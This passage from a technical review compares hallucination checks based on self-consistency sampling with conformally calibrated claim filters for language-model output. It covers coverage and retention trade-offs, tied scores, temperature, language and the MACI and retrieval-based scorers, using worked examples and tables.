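The best version of FactSelfCheck for finding false sentences also depended on the dataset, with the text variant ahead on the biographies and graph frequency ahead on FavaMultiSamples. Sawczyn and colleagues suggest that sentence length, the density of facts and the use of lists could explain this difference. But graph frequency was barely better than chance at finding true sentences in FavaMultiSamples, so its lead there is doubtful.

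Tied scores could have inflated that lead. Graph frequency requires an exact match, and the best version scores a sentence by its least consistent fact, so many sentences may share the lowest possible score. Some software draws a straight line across such ties when it computes the area under the precision–recall curve. With this method, a check that gives every sentence the same score would get about 61 on FavaMultiSamples, higher than any check in the table.

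Drawing more samples raised the AUC-PR for false sentences on the biographies but lowered it on FavaMultiSamples. Ties might also explain that drop. Sawczyn and colleagues attribute it to more cautious scoring, but that can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every suspicion score by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking.

Performance also varies between datasets when the measure doesn't depend on the share of errors. *Decoding Memories* (2025) gives SelfCheckGPT's AUROC for two older models on four sets of questions:

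| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

HaluEval was the hardest dataset for SelfCheckGPT when it checked Llama's answers and the easiest when it checked Falcon's. A check that works well on a dataset with one model may therefore not work well on the same dataset with another.

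### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

A model's samples may agree more about a famous person, because the training data contain more text about that person. A filter would then remove fewer claims from the biography, including fewer false ones, so coverage could be lower for famous people even if the model makes fewer mistakes about them.

The biographies tested by Noh and colleagues allow a partial check of this idea, with Wikipedia page views as a measure of fame. The table gives the retention in each group:

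| Page views | SelfCheck | FSC-text | FSC-KG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Many | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

As expected, all three checks removed the most from biographies of people with the fewest page views. Only FSC-text showed the expected fall in coverage as page views rose. The samples came from a different model than the biographies, so the retention figures measure how much two models agree about famous people rather than how consistent one model is.

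The effect of fame also seems to depend on the cut-off. Noh and colleagues separately tested a frequency score with a calibrated cut-off so strict that it removed 97% to 98% of the claims. With this cut-off, coverage rose from 0.74 to 0.85 as page views increased. One possible reason is that claims repeated in nearly every sample are more often true for well-documented people.

Medical questions that ask for advice show the same link between removal and coverage as FSC-text's biographies. Of the three types of medical question, this was the type where all three checks removed the most claims and had their highest coverage. The answers may also have contained fewer errors to begin with.

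### Temperature

Whether a lower temperature helps coverage depends on whether the model's errors are mostly its most likely answers or its second most likely. Suppose a model gives either a false claim or a true one, and a claim passes the check if it appears in most of five samples. If the false claim has probability 0.6 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.69 and the claim's chance of passing from 68% to 83%. If the false claim instead starts at 0.4, the same change lowers its chance of passing from 32% to 17%.

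Published tests measure how sampling temperature affects ranking, and the effect is usually small. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested SelfCheckGPT on a small Llama model's answers to trivia questions. The AUROC rose from 0.84 at temperature 0.6 to 0.86 at 0.8 and 0.87 at 1.0. After one type of additional training, the figures were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.88, so the highest temperature was no longer the best. Pawar and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but didn't consistently improve detection, and the best setting depended on the dataset.

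The best temperature may also depend on the number of samples. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) studied a related method, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. With many samples, accuracy was often highest at a temperature near 1.0, but the best temperature was lower with fewer samples. If the same holds for claim filters, a developer who reduces the number of samples to save money would also need to retune the temperature.

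### Language

A check can rank answers about equally well in two languages and still leave many more errors in one of them. Datta and colleagues asked four models factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Llama 70B named the right capital for 86% of places in English but 31% in Urdu, yet the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's n-gram variant differed by only about 0.05 between the two languages.

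The accuracy gap is probably somewhat overstated. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer, and a manual check found that this rule often rejected correct non-English answers because of spelling differences. For the capitals, the rule matched human judgment on 90% of the English answers and about 80% of the others.

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are relatively robust across languages, but their results include exceptions. When the same model named the country a place is in, its accuracy was 84% in English and 56% in Hindi. This drop was smaller than the one for capitals in Urdu, but SelfCheckGPT's AUROC differed by about 0.21 between English and Hindi.

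A check that works equally well in both languages would still have very different coverage in each. Suppose a filter misses 20% of false claims, and each response has ten independent claims. If 14% of the claims are false, as in the English answers about capitals, coverage is (1 − 0.14 × 0.2)^10, or about 75%. If 69% are false, as in the Urdu answers, coverage is about 23%.

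## What happens when the cut-off is calibrated to a target

A cut-off of 0.5 can clear most responses on one topic and few on another, so a developer who sets it has not chosen a particular coverage. With conformal calibration, the developer chooses the coverage and uses a set of labelled responses to determine the cut-off. Filters calibrated this way usually reach their targets, but with frequency scores they may have to delete nearly everything to do so.

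### Fixed cut-offs

For their correction experiment, Sawczyn and colleagues chose the cut-off for each check that gave the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On their inconsistency scale, where a high score marks a likely error, the cut-off was 0.3 for FactSelfCheck's text variant and 0.75 for SelfCheckGPT's Prompt variant. These correspond to consistency scores of 0.7 and 0.25. With 20 samples, FactSelfCheck flags a fact unless about 14 samples support it, and SelfCheckGPT flags a sentence unless about five do.

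Neither number corresponds to a level of coverage. The F1 score pools results from all passages, so it does not show how many passages ended up free of errors.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how well agreement between samples predicts whether the most common answer is correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark but never exceeded 0.6, so even a high cut-off lets many wrong answers through. The correlation also varied with the model and the benchmark, so a cut-off that suits one combination may not suit another.

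### How conformal calibration works

Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction, an established statistical method, to the filtering of claims. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n responses of the kind that the filter will handle, score their claims, and label each claim true or false.
2. For each response, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A cut-off has to be at least this strict to clear the response. If the response has no false claims, record the lowest possible value.
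3. Sort the n recorded values from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the cut-off.
4. In new responses, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

In this version, the filter must also remove any claim that scores exactly at the cut-off, because the cut-off is the score of a false claim.

Suppose a developer labels ten responses and scores their claims against 20 samples. Two responses contain no false claims. In the other eight, the highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95. A new response has five claims, with scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. The table shows what happens to it at four targets:

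| Target coverage | Position in the sorted list | Cut-off | Claims kept in the new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6th | 0.40 | 4 of 5 |
| 80% | 9th | 0.80 | 3 of 5 |
| 90% | 10th | 0.95 | 1 of 5 |
| 95% | 11th | none | 0 of 5 |

At the 90% target, one false claim with a score of 0.95 sets the cut-off for every future response. At the 95% target, the cut-off would be the eleventh value in a list of ten, so the only safe choice is to delete every claim. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled responses, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

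The procedure works because the new response is the same kind of response as the labelled ones. If someone labelled it too, there would be eleven recorded values, and the new response's value would be equally likely to have any rank among them. At the 90% target, the procedure fails only if the new response's highest-scoring false claim scores higher than every false claim in the ten labelled responses, which has a probability of at most 1/11, or about 9%.

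In general, the probability that no false claim survives is at least the target and only slightly above it:

1 − α ≤ P(no surviving false claim) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit requires that no two responses have the same recorded value. Both limits require exchangeability, meaning that the labelled responses and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but poor scores require a stricter cut-off, which lowers retention.

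### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a single set can give a cut-off that is too lenient. Mohri and Hashimoto split each of their datasets 1,000 times into 25 responses for calibration and 25 for testing. Coverage averaged close to the target but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 responses. With 1,500 calibration responses, the number Noh and colleagues used, the choice of calibration set adds a standard deviation of less than 0.01 at a 90% target.

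The guarantee also holds only on average across different kinds of response. Noh and colleagues applied Mohri and Hashimoto's method to medical answers, with a target of 80%. Coverage was 84% for the answers with the lowest estimated risk of false claims and 73% for those with the highest.

If new responses differ from the labelled ones, the guarantee no longer applies. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 outputs and used them on text from other models. Coverage fell below strict targets, most of all on mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and coverage dropped sharply. Adding enough such claims to the calibration set brought coverage back to the target, but the filters then removed every claim from many more responses. These filters didn't use self-consistency scores, but conformal calibration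 assumes that new responses are like the labelled ones whatever score it uses.

Noh and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by calibrating their own filter on medical answers with high average consistency scores and applying it to answers with low scores. At an 80% target, coverage was between 65% and 77%, depending on the risk group. Resampling the calibration answers to resemble the test answers brought coverage to between 75% and 84%.

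### The cost with frequency scores

Noh and colleagues compared two calibrated filters that use frequency scores. The basic filter, from Mohri and Hashimoto, applies one cut-off to all responses. The conditional filter, from Cherian and colleagues, varies the cut-off with features of the prompt and the response.

The conditional filter finds its cut-offs by quantile regression, which predicts a value that a chosen share of cases will stay below, rather than an average. For a 90% target, the fitting procedure penalises a cut-off that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If the features identify groups of responses, such as those on medical topics, the filter reaches the target within each group as well as overall.

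The table shows averages over 30 repetitions:

| Dataset | Target | Basic: coverage | Basic: retention | Conditional: coverage | Conditional: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 80% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| MedLFQA | 90% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| MedLFQA | 95% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| WikiBio | 80% | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| WikiBio | 90% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
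| WikiBio | 95% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| ExpertQA | 80% | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| ExpertQA | 90% | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ExpertQA | 95% | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Calibration solves the problem of unpredictable coverage on the medical answers and the biographies. Without calibration, SelfCheck's coverage was 0.56 and 0.12 on these datasets, while both calibrated filters came within about two percentage points of every target.

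The basic filter reached its targets by deleting almost everything. At the 90% target, it kept 2% of the claims in the medical answers and 1% of those in the biographies. That is about one claim for every three medical answers and one for every four biographies, so most responses almost certainly had no claims left.

The conditional filter kept 31% and 11% at the same target. Cherian and colleagues got a similar result in their own test on medical questions, where the frequency score gave an average retention of 24% at a 90% target. A learned combination of four scores raised retention to 39%.

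Cherian and colleagues also offer a version that lowers the target for a response when a strict target would delete too much. Noh and colleagues tested it on the biographies, set to keep about as much text as their own filter did at a 90% target. It kept 26% of the claims, but its coverage was only 0.72.

### Why the first results looked better

Mohri and Hashimoto reported far better results. At a target of 80% coverage, their filter kept about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies, and most biographies lost around half their claims rather than all of them. The one about the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore kept only his nationality, region, occupation and years of birth and death. At the same target, the basic filter in Noh and colleagues' test kept 2% of biography claims, so the stricter targets in that test can't explain the gap.

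Mohri and Hashimoto used a second score in addition to frequency. When claims had the same frequency score, they ranked them by GPT-4's stated confidence in each one. Such ties are common with only five samples per response, so the confidence score could have determined much of the ranking.

The labels also differ. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand, while the later test used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which probably marked some true claims false, such as the one about joint stiffness in reactive arthritis. A well-known fact like this is likely to appear in every sample, so if it is mislabelled, it counts as a false claim with the top score. If more than 10% of the calibration responses contain such a mislabelled claim, a 90% target forces the cut-off to the top of the scale, even if all the claims are true.

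According to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), the quality of a filtered response depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones and on how common false claims are to begin with. In Mohri and Hashimoto's test, 25–30% of the biographies had no errors before filtering, compared with at most 12% in Noh and colleagues' test.

Results on reasoning problems suggest that a calibrated filter can keep more claims when the model's original output is more accurate. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a step only if it also keeps the earlier steps it depends on. At 90% coverage, it retained close to 80% of the claims. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) tested the same filter on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 mathematics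 problems. Before filtering, 81% of these solutions were free of errors, so a target of 80% would require no filtering.

At a stricter target of 97%, the filter with frequency scores still kept an average of only 0.73 out of 7.3 claims per problem. Valid but unusual methods also received low scores. One correct solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely used them in other samples, so key steps had a frequency of zero, and at a 94% target the filter deleted all 12 steps. A filter that Hittesdorf and colleagues trained on several features, including each step's position in the argument, kept nine.

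Noh and colleagues used samples from a different model, and Mohri and Hashimoto's test was small. Either could also have contributed to the gap. No published test changes these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Tied scores

With K samples, a frequency score can take only K + 1 values. Five samples give 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a filter has only a few cut-offs to choose from. To remove a false claim that appears in all five samples, the filter has to remove every other claim that scores 1.

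A made-up example shows the effect on coverage. Of 100 responses, 30 have no false claims. In 35 others, the highest-scoring false claim scores 0.6 or less, in 17 it scores 0.8, and in 18 it scores 1. The strictest three options are:

| Claims kept | Responses that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0.8 and 1 | 35 | 65% |
| Scores of 1 only | 18 | 82% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

A developer who asks for 70% or 80% gets 82%, and one who asks for 90% gets an empty page every time.

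Random tie-breaking makes the levels in between possible. The software adds a tiny random number to each score, so the cut-off can fall among the claims that scored 1. At 90% coverage in the example, only 10 of the 18 problem responses may fail. If each contains one top-scoring false claim, the filter can keep about 56% of all top-scoring claims. If each contains five, it can keep only about 15%. The deletions are random, so the filter removes true claims at the same rate as false ones.

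More samples reduce the number of ties. A claim that the model makes 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of appearing in all of 5 samples, but only a 12% chance of appearing in all of 20. A claim that it makes 99% of the time still has an 82% chance of appearing in all 20. Twenty samples can therefore separate the two claims much better than five, which helps if the more frequent claim is the true one. Taking more samples doesn't help with errors that the model makes almost every time.

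Most of a strong model's remaining errors can be of this kind. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test five times each. Replacing its first answer with its most common one corrected only 18 answers. When the leading models got a question wrong, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Multiple-choice questions leave less room for variation than a biography does.

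Scores with more possible values may also help. Chen and colleagues had models rate claims directly and found that numerical ratings consistently worked better than yes-or-no ones. This could be partly because numerical ratings produce fewer ties, although they can also carry more information.

Ties may explain the odd results on ExpertQA, where the basic filter had a coverage of 0.91 and a retention of 0.13 at all three targets. Noh and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, so this explanation is an inference. Suppose about 13% of the claims share the top score, and 9% of the responses have a false claim among them. If including the next-highest score would bring coverage below 80%, the filter would keep only the top-scoring claims at both the 80% and 90% targets. A 95% target would require deleting those claims too, but the filter apparently kept them and missed its target, which the guarantee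 doesn't allow. The conditional filter's coverage was also the same at all three targets, at 0.85.

The other two datasets don't show this pattern, and the basic filter came within one percentage point of every target on them. That would be unlikely if many claims tied for the top score and nothing separated them, so either those scores had more possible values or the software broke the ties. Noh and colleagues don't describe how they handled ties, so the stuck coverage on ExpertQA could also have another cause.

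### Multiplying the scores

The basic and conditional filters both calibrate on a single claim per response, the highest-scoring false one. Noh and colleagues argue that this makes the cut-off too sensitive to one badly scored claim. Their alternative uses the scores of all the retained claims. It ranks the claims in a response from highest to lowest score and keeps them in that order for as long as the product of their scores doesn't fall below a cut-off.

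The idea comes from an ideal case in which each score is the exact probability that the claim is true and the claims are independent. The product is then the probability that every retained claim is true. Suppose a response has claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60:

| Claims kept | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.922 |
| 4 | 0.830 |
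| 5 | 0.498 |

For a 90% target, the filter keeps three claims, which gives a coverage of 92.2%. This is slightly above the target, so the filter also keeps the fourth claim at random about 24% of the time, which brings coverage down to exactly 90%.

Real scores are not exact probabilities, so the cut-off for the product still has to come from labelled responses. For each labelled response, the software finds the lowest cut-off at which every retained claim is true. It then sorts these cut-offs and picks one as before. Noh and colleagues do this separately for each group of responses.

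To separate the effect of this rule from the effect of better scores, they gave all three filters the same frequency score and tested them on MedLFQA. The table shows the results at a 90% target:

| Estimated risk | Basic: coverage | Basic: retention | Conditional: coverage | Conditional: retention | Multiplying: coverage | Multiplying: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
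| Medium | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| High | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The filter that multiplies scores kept 36% to 49% of the claims, while the basic filter kept 1% to 3%. Both used the same scores, so much of the loss must come from the basic filter's calibration rule. Frequency scores are informative enough to keep over a third of the claims in these answers at 90% coverage, but a single cut-off leaves most of that information unused.

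However, most of the improvement doesn't depend on multiplication. The conditional filter, which also judges each response by its highest-scoring false claim, already kept 22% to 41%. Multiplying added another 7 to 14 percentage points, but that gain may have other causes, because the third filter also calibrates each risk group separately and makes some decisions at random.

It is also unclear whether the software follows the rule as described. Noh and colleagues say in their appendix that the software starts with the least certain claim and multiplies the values of one minus each score. This can select different claims than multiplying the scores themselves would.

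Even with the new rule, which multiplies scores, the filter deleted most of the claims at strict targets. It kept 24% to 32% of them at a 95% target, and less than half in every risk group at 90%. Noh and colleagues report this comparison only for the medical answers. The biographies would be a harder test, since the conditional filter kept only 11% of their claims at a 90% target.

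## How filters with other scores perform at strict targets

Even with the best calibration rule, filters with frequency scores deleted more than half of the claims in medical answers at a 90% target. Sampling may be a poor way to score claims, or strict targets may require heavy deletion with any score. Filters that don't compare sampled responses help separate these explanations, and they also usually delete at least half of the text at strict targets.

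### MACI's three-model score

Noh and colleagues' own filter, MACI (Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference), uses the rule that multiplies scores, but takes the scores from three open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3). Each model receives the original prompt and one claim, with instructions to act as a fact-checker and state the probability that the claim is true. The instructions include a scale on which 0.8 to 0.9 means experts widely accept the claim and 0.4 to 0.6 means the evidence is unclear.

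The claim's score is a weighted average of the three probabilities:

Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The software fits them on labelled responses. For each candidate set of weights, it finds the cut-off that keeps a fixed share of the true claims, say 90%, and measures how many false claims also pass. For each group of responses, it then chooses the weights that let through the fewest false claims.

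Combining models helps because they tend to miss different false claims. In tests on MedLFQA, retention rose as the ensemble grew from one model to three, and fitted weights worked better than equal ones. The score can still fail on a misconception that all three models share.

### MACI's results

MACI's coverage was within one percentage point of the target in every row of this table, which gives its retention:

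| Dataset | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| WikiBio | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| ExpertQA | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Filtering at these rates would leave a typical medical answer with about 12 of its 17 claims at the 80% target, eight or nine at 90%, and five at 95%. A biography with 27 claims would be left with about 12 at 80%, seven at 90%, and three or four at 95%. The ExpertQA answers average only about six claims, so a retention of 0.10 probably means that many of them had no claims left.

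The ExpertQA retention of 0.15 at the 90% target looks too low. Noh and colleagues also report retention for the three subject areas that make up the dataset, and it is 0.21 or 0.22 in each. An overall average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the 0.15 may be a misprint or come from a run with different groups.

Filters with stronger guarantees remove even more text. Noh and colleagues also tested a filter designed to hold its coverage across score ranges as well as risk groups. At a 90% target, it kept only 1% to 3% of the claims in the biographies.

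### Frequency scores under the same rule

MACI kept far more text than the earlier calibrated filters, but most of its advantage doesn't come from the three-model score. Noh and colleagues ran MACI's calibration rule on the medical answers with each kind of score. The table gives the retention:

| Estimated risk | 80%: frequency | 80%: three models | 90%: frequency | 90%: three models | 95%: frequency | 95%: three models |
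|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Medium | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| High | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Replacing frequency scores with the three-model score increased coverage by at most eight percentage points, and by almost nothing in the medium-risk group. Raising the target from 80% to 95% reduced coverage by 34 to 41 points with either score. Calibration may explain part of the small gap between the scores, because the frequency version slightly exceeded most of its targets and so deleted slightly more claims than necessary.

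For these medical answers, the strict target accounts for much more of the loss than sampling does. Noh and colleagues don't report this comparison for the biographies, where frequency scores might do worse. Labelling errors also limit both scores, because a well-known fact that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly marked as false will probably get a high rating from all three models too.

### The cost of near-certainty

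Strict targets can be expensive even when every score is an exact probability. Suppose an answer has 17 independent claims, all equally likely to be true. The table shows how many of them the filter can keep before the probability that all are true falls below the target:

| Probability that each claim is true | Kept at 80% | Kept at 90% | Kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11 of 17 | 5 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
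| 0.99 | 17 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| 0.995 | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 10 of 17 |

If each claim has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the filter keeps 59% of claims at a 90% target and 29% at a 95% target. MACI's results on medical answers are similar, at 50% and 30%. The filter would keep the whole answer at a 95% target only if each claim's probability were at least about 0.997.

A better scorer reduces the loss of true claims by giving claims scores closer to 0 or 1. A perfect scorer would give every true claim a 1 and every false claim a 0, so the filter would delete only the errors. Real scorers give many true claims intermediate scores, and a strict target forces the filter to delete most of those.

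### Scoring time

MACI's score took 1.20 seconds per biography to compute, compared with 3.25 seconds for SelfCheck and 19.30 for FSC-KG. Scoring and filtering all 500 test biographies took about 10 minutes with MACI, compared with 27 for the conditional filter of Cherian and colleagues, which needs sampled responses.

Noh and colleagues mention only Llama-3.3-70B when describing how they measured these times, so the 1.20 seconds may cover only one of the three models. If the software queries all three at once, the wait depends on the slowest. Unlike an uncalibrated sampling check, MACI also needs 1,500 labelled responses to set its weights and cut-offs, and the comparison leaves out the work of labelling them.

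### When the questions change

MACI's guarantee failed when Noh and colleagues calibrated it on medical answers with high SelfCheck scores and used it on answers with low ones. Reweighting the calibration answers only partly corrected the failure.

To reweight the calibration answers, the software trains a simple classifier to tell them from test answers using the average and spread of their SelfCheck scores and the lengths of the prompt and response. If the classifier gives a calibration answer a probability q of being a test answer, that answer's weight is q/(1 − q), which is 4 for q = 0.8 and 0.25 for q = 0.2. The software then resamples the calibration set in proportion to these weights and calibrates again.

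| Target | Estimated risk | Coverage before | Coverage after | Retention before | Retention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Low | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 80% | Medium | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 80% | High | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 90% | Low | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 90% | Medium | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 90% | High | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Reweighting raised coverage in the low- and medium-risk groups, but at the 80% target coverage fell slightly in the high-risk group. At the 90% target, retention of medium-risk answers fell by half, although Noh and colleagues describe retention after reweighting as comparable. Coverage in that group rose to 0.94, so the reweighted filter was stricter than necessary.

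The test also favoured the repair, because Noh and colleagues created the mismatch by sorting answers by their average SelfCheck score, which is one of the features the classifier uses. A change in real users' questions might not affect that score at all. The repair also requires SelfCheck scores for every answer, so it needs the repeated sampling that MACI avoids.

### Scores based on retrieved documents

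A system with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds before the model writes an answer. A filter can then score each claim against those passages instead of against other samples. The two studies by Rehman and Yeh use cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning according to a small language model:

Score = the highest value, over all retrieved passages, of (similarity of passage and query × similarity of passage and claim)

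A score below zero counts as zero. If one passage has similarities of 0.8 to the query and 0.9 to the claim, and another has 0.5 and 0.95, the products are 0.72 and 0.475, and the claim gets the larger, 0.72. The score measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the claim, which is a weaker condition than supporting it. A claim with the wrong year can be nearly as similar to a passage as the same claim with the right year.

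In their October 2026 study, Rehman and Yeh let the model decide whether to search again, up to a limit of three searches. They tested GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B on 60 questions from each of three sets: HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table gives percentages, and "supported" refers to answers in which every claim had support before filtering:

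| Model | Questions | Supported | Non-empty at 90% | Claims kept at 90% | Non-empty at 95% | Claims kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 81 | 80 | 62 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 65 | 51 | 36 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 85 | 74 | 70 | 51 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 71 | 78 | 60 | 39 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 65 | 51 | 34 | 21 | 12 |
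| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 67 | 73 | 56 | 60 | 39 |

At the 95% target, the filter kept 11% to 43% of all claims, and 17% to 60% of the answers still contained at least one claim. The newer model had no clear advantage, but each model checked its own claims, so the standards may have differed.

The small calibration sets explain part of the sharp drop in the share of claims kept between the 90% and 95% targets. Each run used 30 answers for calibration and 30 for testing. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target sets the cut-off at the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set. This gives an expected coverage of 30/31, or about 97%, so the filter is stricter than the target requires. For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, the share of claims kept fell from 49% at a 92.5% target to 24% at 95%. A larger calibration set would probably make this last drop smaller.

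The September 2026 study by Rehman and Yeh mainly tested multi-hop retrieval, in which the system uses the results of one search to write the next query. It also included a reference test with a single search, using Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA:

| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Kept claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 90% |
| 85% | 72% | 53% | 91% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 91% |
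| 92.5% | 45% | 26% | 89% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 87% |

The last column doesn't rise with the target. The strictest filter kept only a ninth of the claims, and those were no more likely to be supported than the claims a much looser filter kept. The highest similarity scores therefore seem to indicate little about support, though at the 95% target only about six of the 30 test answers had any claims left. In the multi-hop tests, the filter kept 20% to 60% of the claims at a 90% target and 4% to 31% at 95%.

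Support from a document is also different from truth. In both studies, a language model labelled the claims, and only those labelled "supported" counted as correct. A true claim counts as an error if no passage mentions it or if the model labels it irrelevant. An outdated or mistaken passage can make a false claim count as correct. Coverage of 95% in these studies means that 95% of the answers contained no unsupported claims, and the share that contained no false claims can be higher or lower.

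### The choice of scorer

Chen and colleagues compared scorers more systematically in March 2026. They supplied a reference text for every question, so failed searches could not affect the results. In one group of scorers, a language model reads the text and rates each claim. In the other, a small NLI model computes how strongly the text entails the claim.

On biographies at a 90% target, the NLI model that read the whole reference text matched or beat the language models' ratings. A larger language model didn't reliably help. Ratings improved with size among the Llama models, got worse among the Qwen3 models and showed no pattern among the SmolLM2 models. Access to the reference text helped more consistently. With it, the filter using Qwen3-4B's ratings kept more of the true claims in mathematics solutions. Averaging five ratings also helped, but asking the model to reason step by step or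 highlight evidence had no dependable effect.

The small scorer takes much less computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that processing 2,000 tokens takes 4.9 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations with the NLI model and 1.44 × 10¹³ with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The second figure is about 29 times the first, but they describe the difference as more than 100 times. A ratio above 100 would fit if gpt-oss-20b rated each claim five times, as the language models did in some of Chen and colleagues' other tests.

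At high targets, the filters kept only a small share of the true claims with every scorer in the comparison. Entailment scores also didn't solve the problem of changed conditions. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on GPT-4's claims and tested on text from Qwen3-4B, some entailment scores still reached the target, but the filter deleted many more true claims. The same scores behaved differently on text from two other models.

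### Adaptive cut-offs

A single cut-off can be too strict for one topic and too lenient for another. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* describes a filter that adjusts its strictness to each prompt. A small neural network takes a numerical summary of the prompt and predicts how strict the cut-off should be. The filter divides the claim scores by this prediction, then uses separate labelled responses to calibrate one cut-off for the rescaled scores.

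For text from Mistral 7B on eight topics, with a target of 80%, the adjustment reduced the average gap between a topic's coverage and the target from 3.60 percentage points to 0.87. It hardly changed the total amount of deleted text, and the filter removed between 80% and 92% of the claims, depending on the topic, with or without it. The filter scored claims using the model's own token probabilities, without repeated sampling, so a filter can lose most of the text at a fairly mild target even if it doesn't use a self-consistency check.

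### Filtering steps that depend on each other

In a mathematical argument, deleting one step can make a later one meaningless. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line. An ordinary filter deleted the step that calculated the slope from one pair of points but kept the next step, which set that slope equal to another. The remaining text contained no false claims, but a reader couldn't follow it.

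The proposed filter avoids such gaps by having GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps depend on which. Every remaining step must follow from the problem, accepted facts and the steps before it. Under this standard, which is stricter than having no false claims, the filter's retention is about 80% at 90% coverage.

### Calibrating the generation itself

Because a filter can't replace the claims it deletes, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, use calibration to decide which whole responses the system may give. The model drafts several responses, and another language model rates each claim assuming the earlier claims in the draft are true. The software multiplies each draft's ratings, discards drafts whose product falls below a calibrated cut-off, and returns one of the remaining drafts or declines to answer.

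On biographies and mathematics problems, this method gave the same guarantee as a filter that deletes claims afterwards, and its responses were more useful. Multiplying the ratings should favour short drafts. If every claim is rated 0.95, a draft with five claims scores 0.77 and one with 20 claims scores 0.36.

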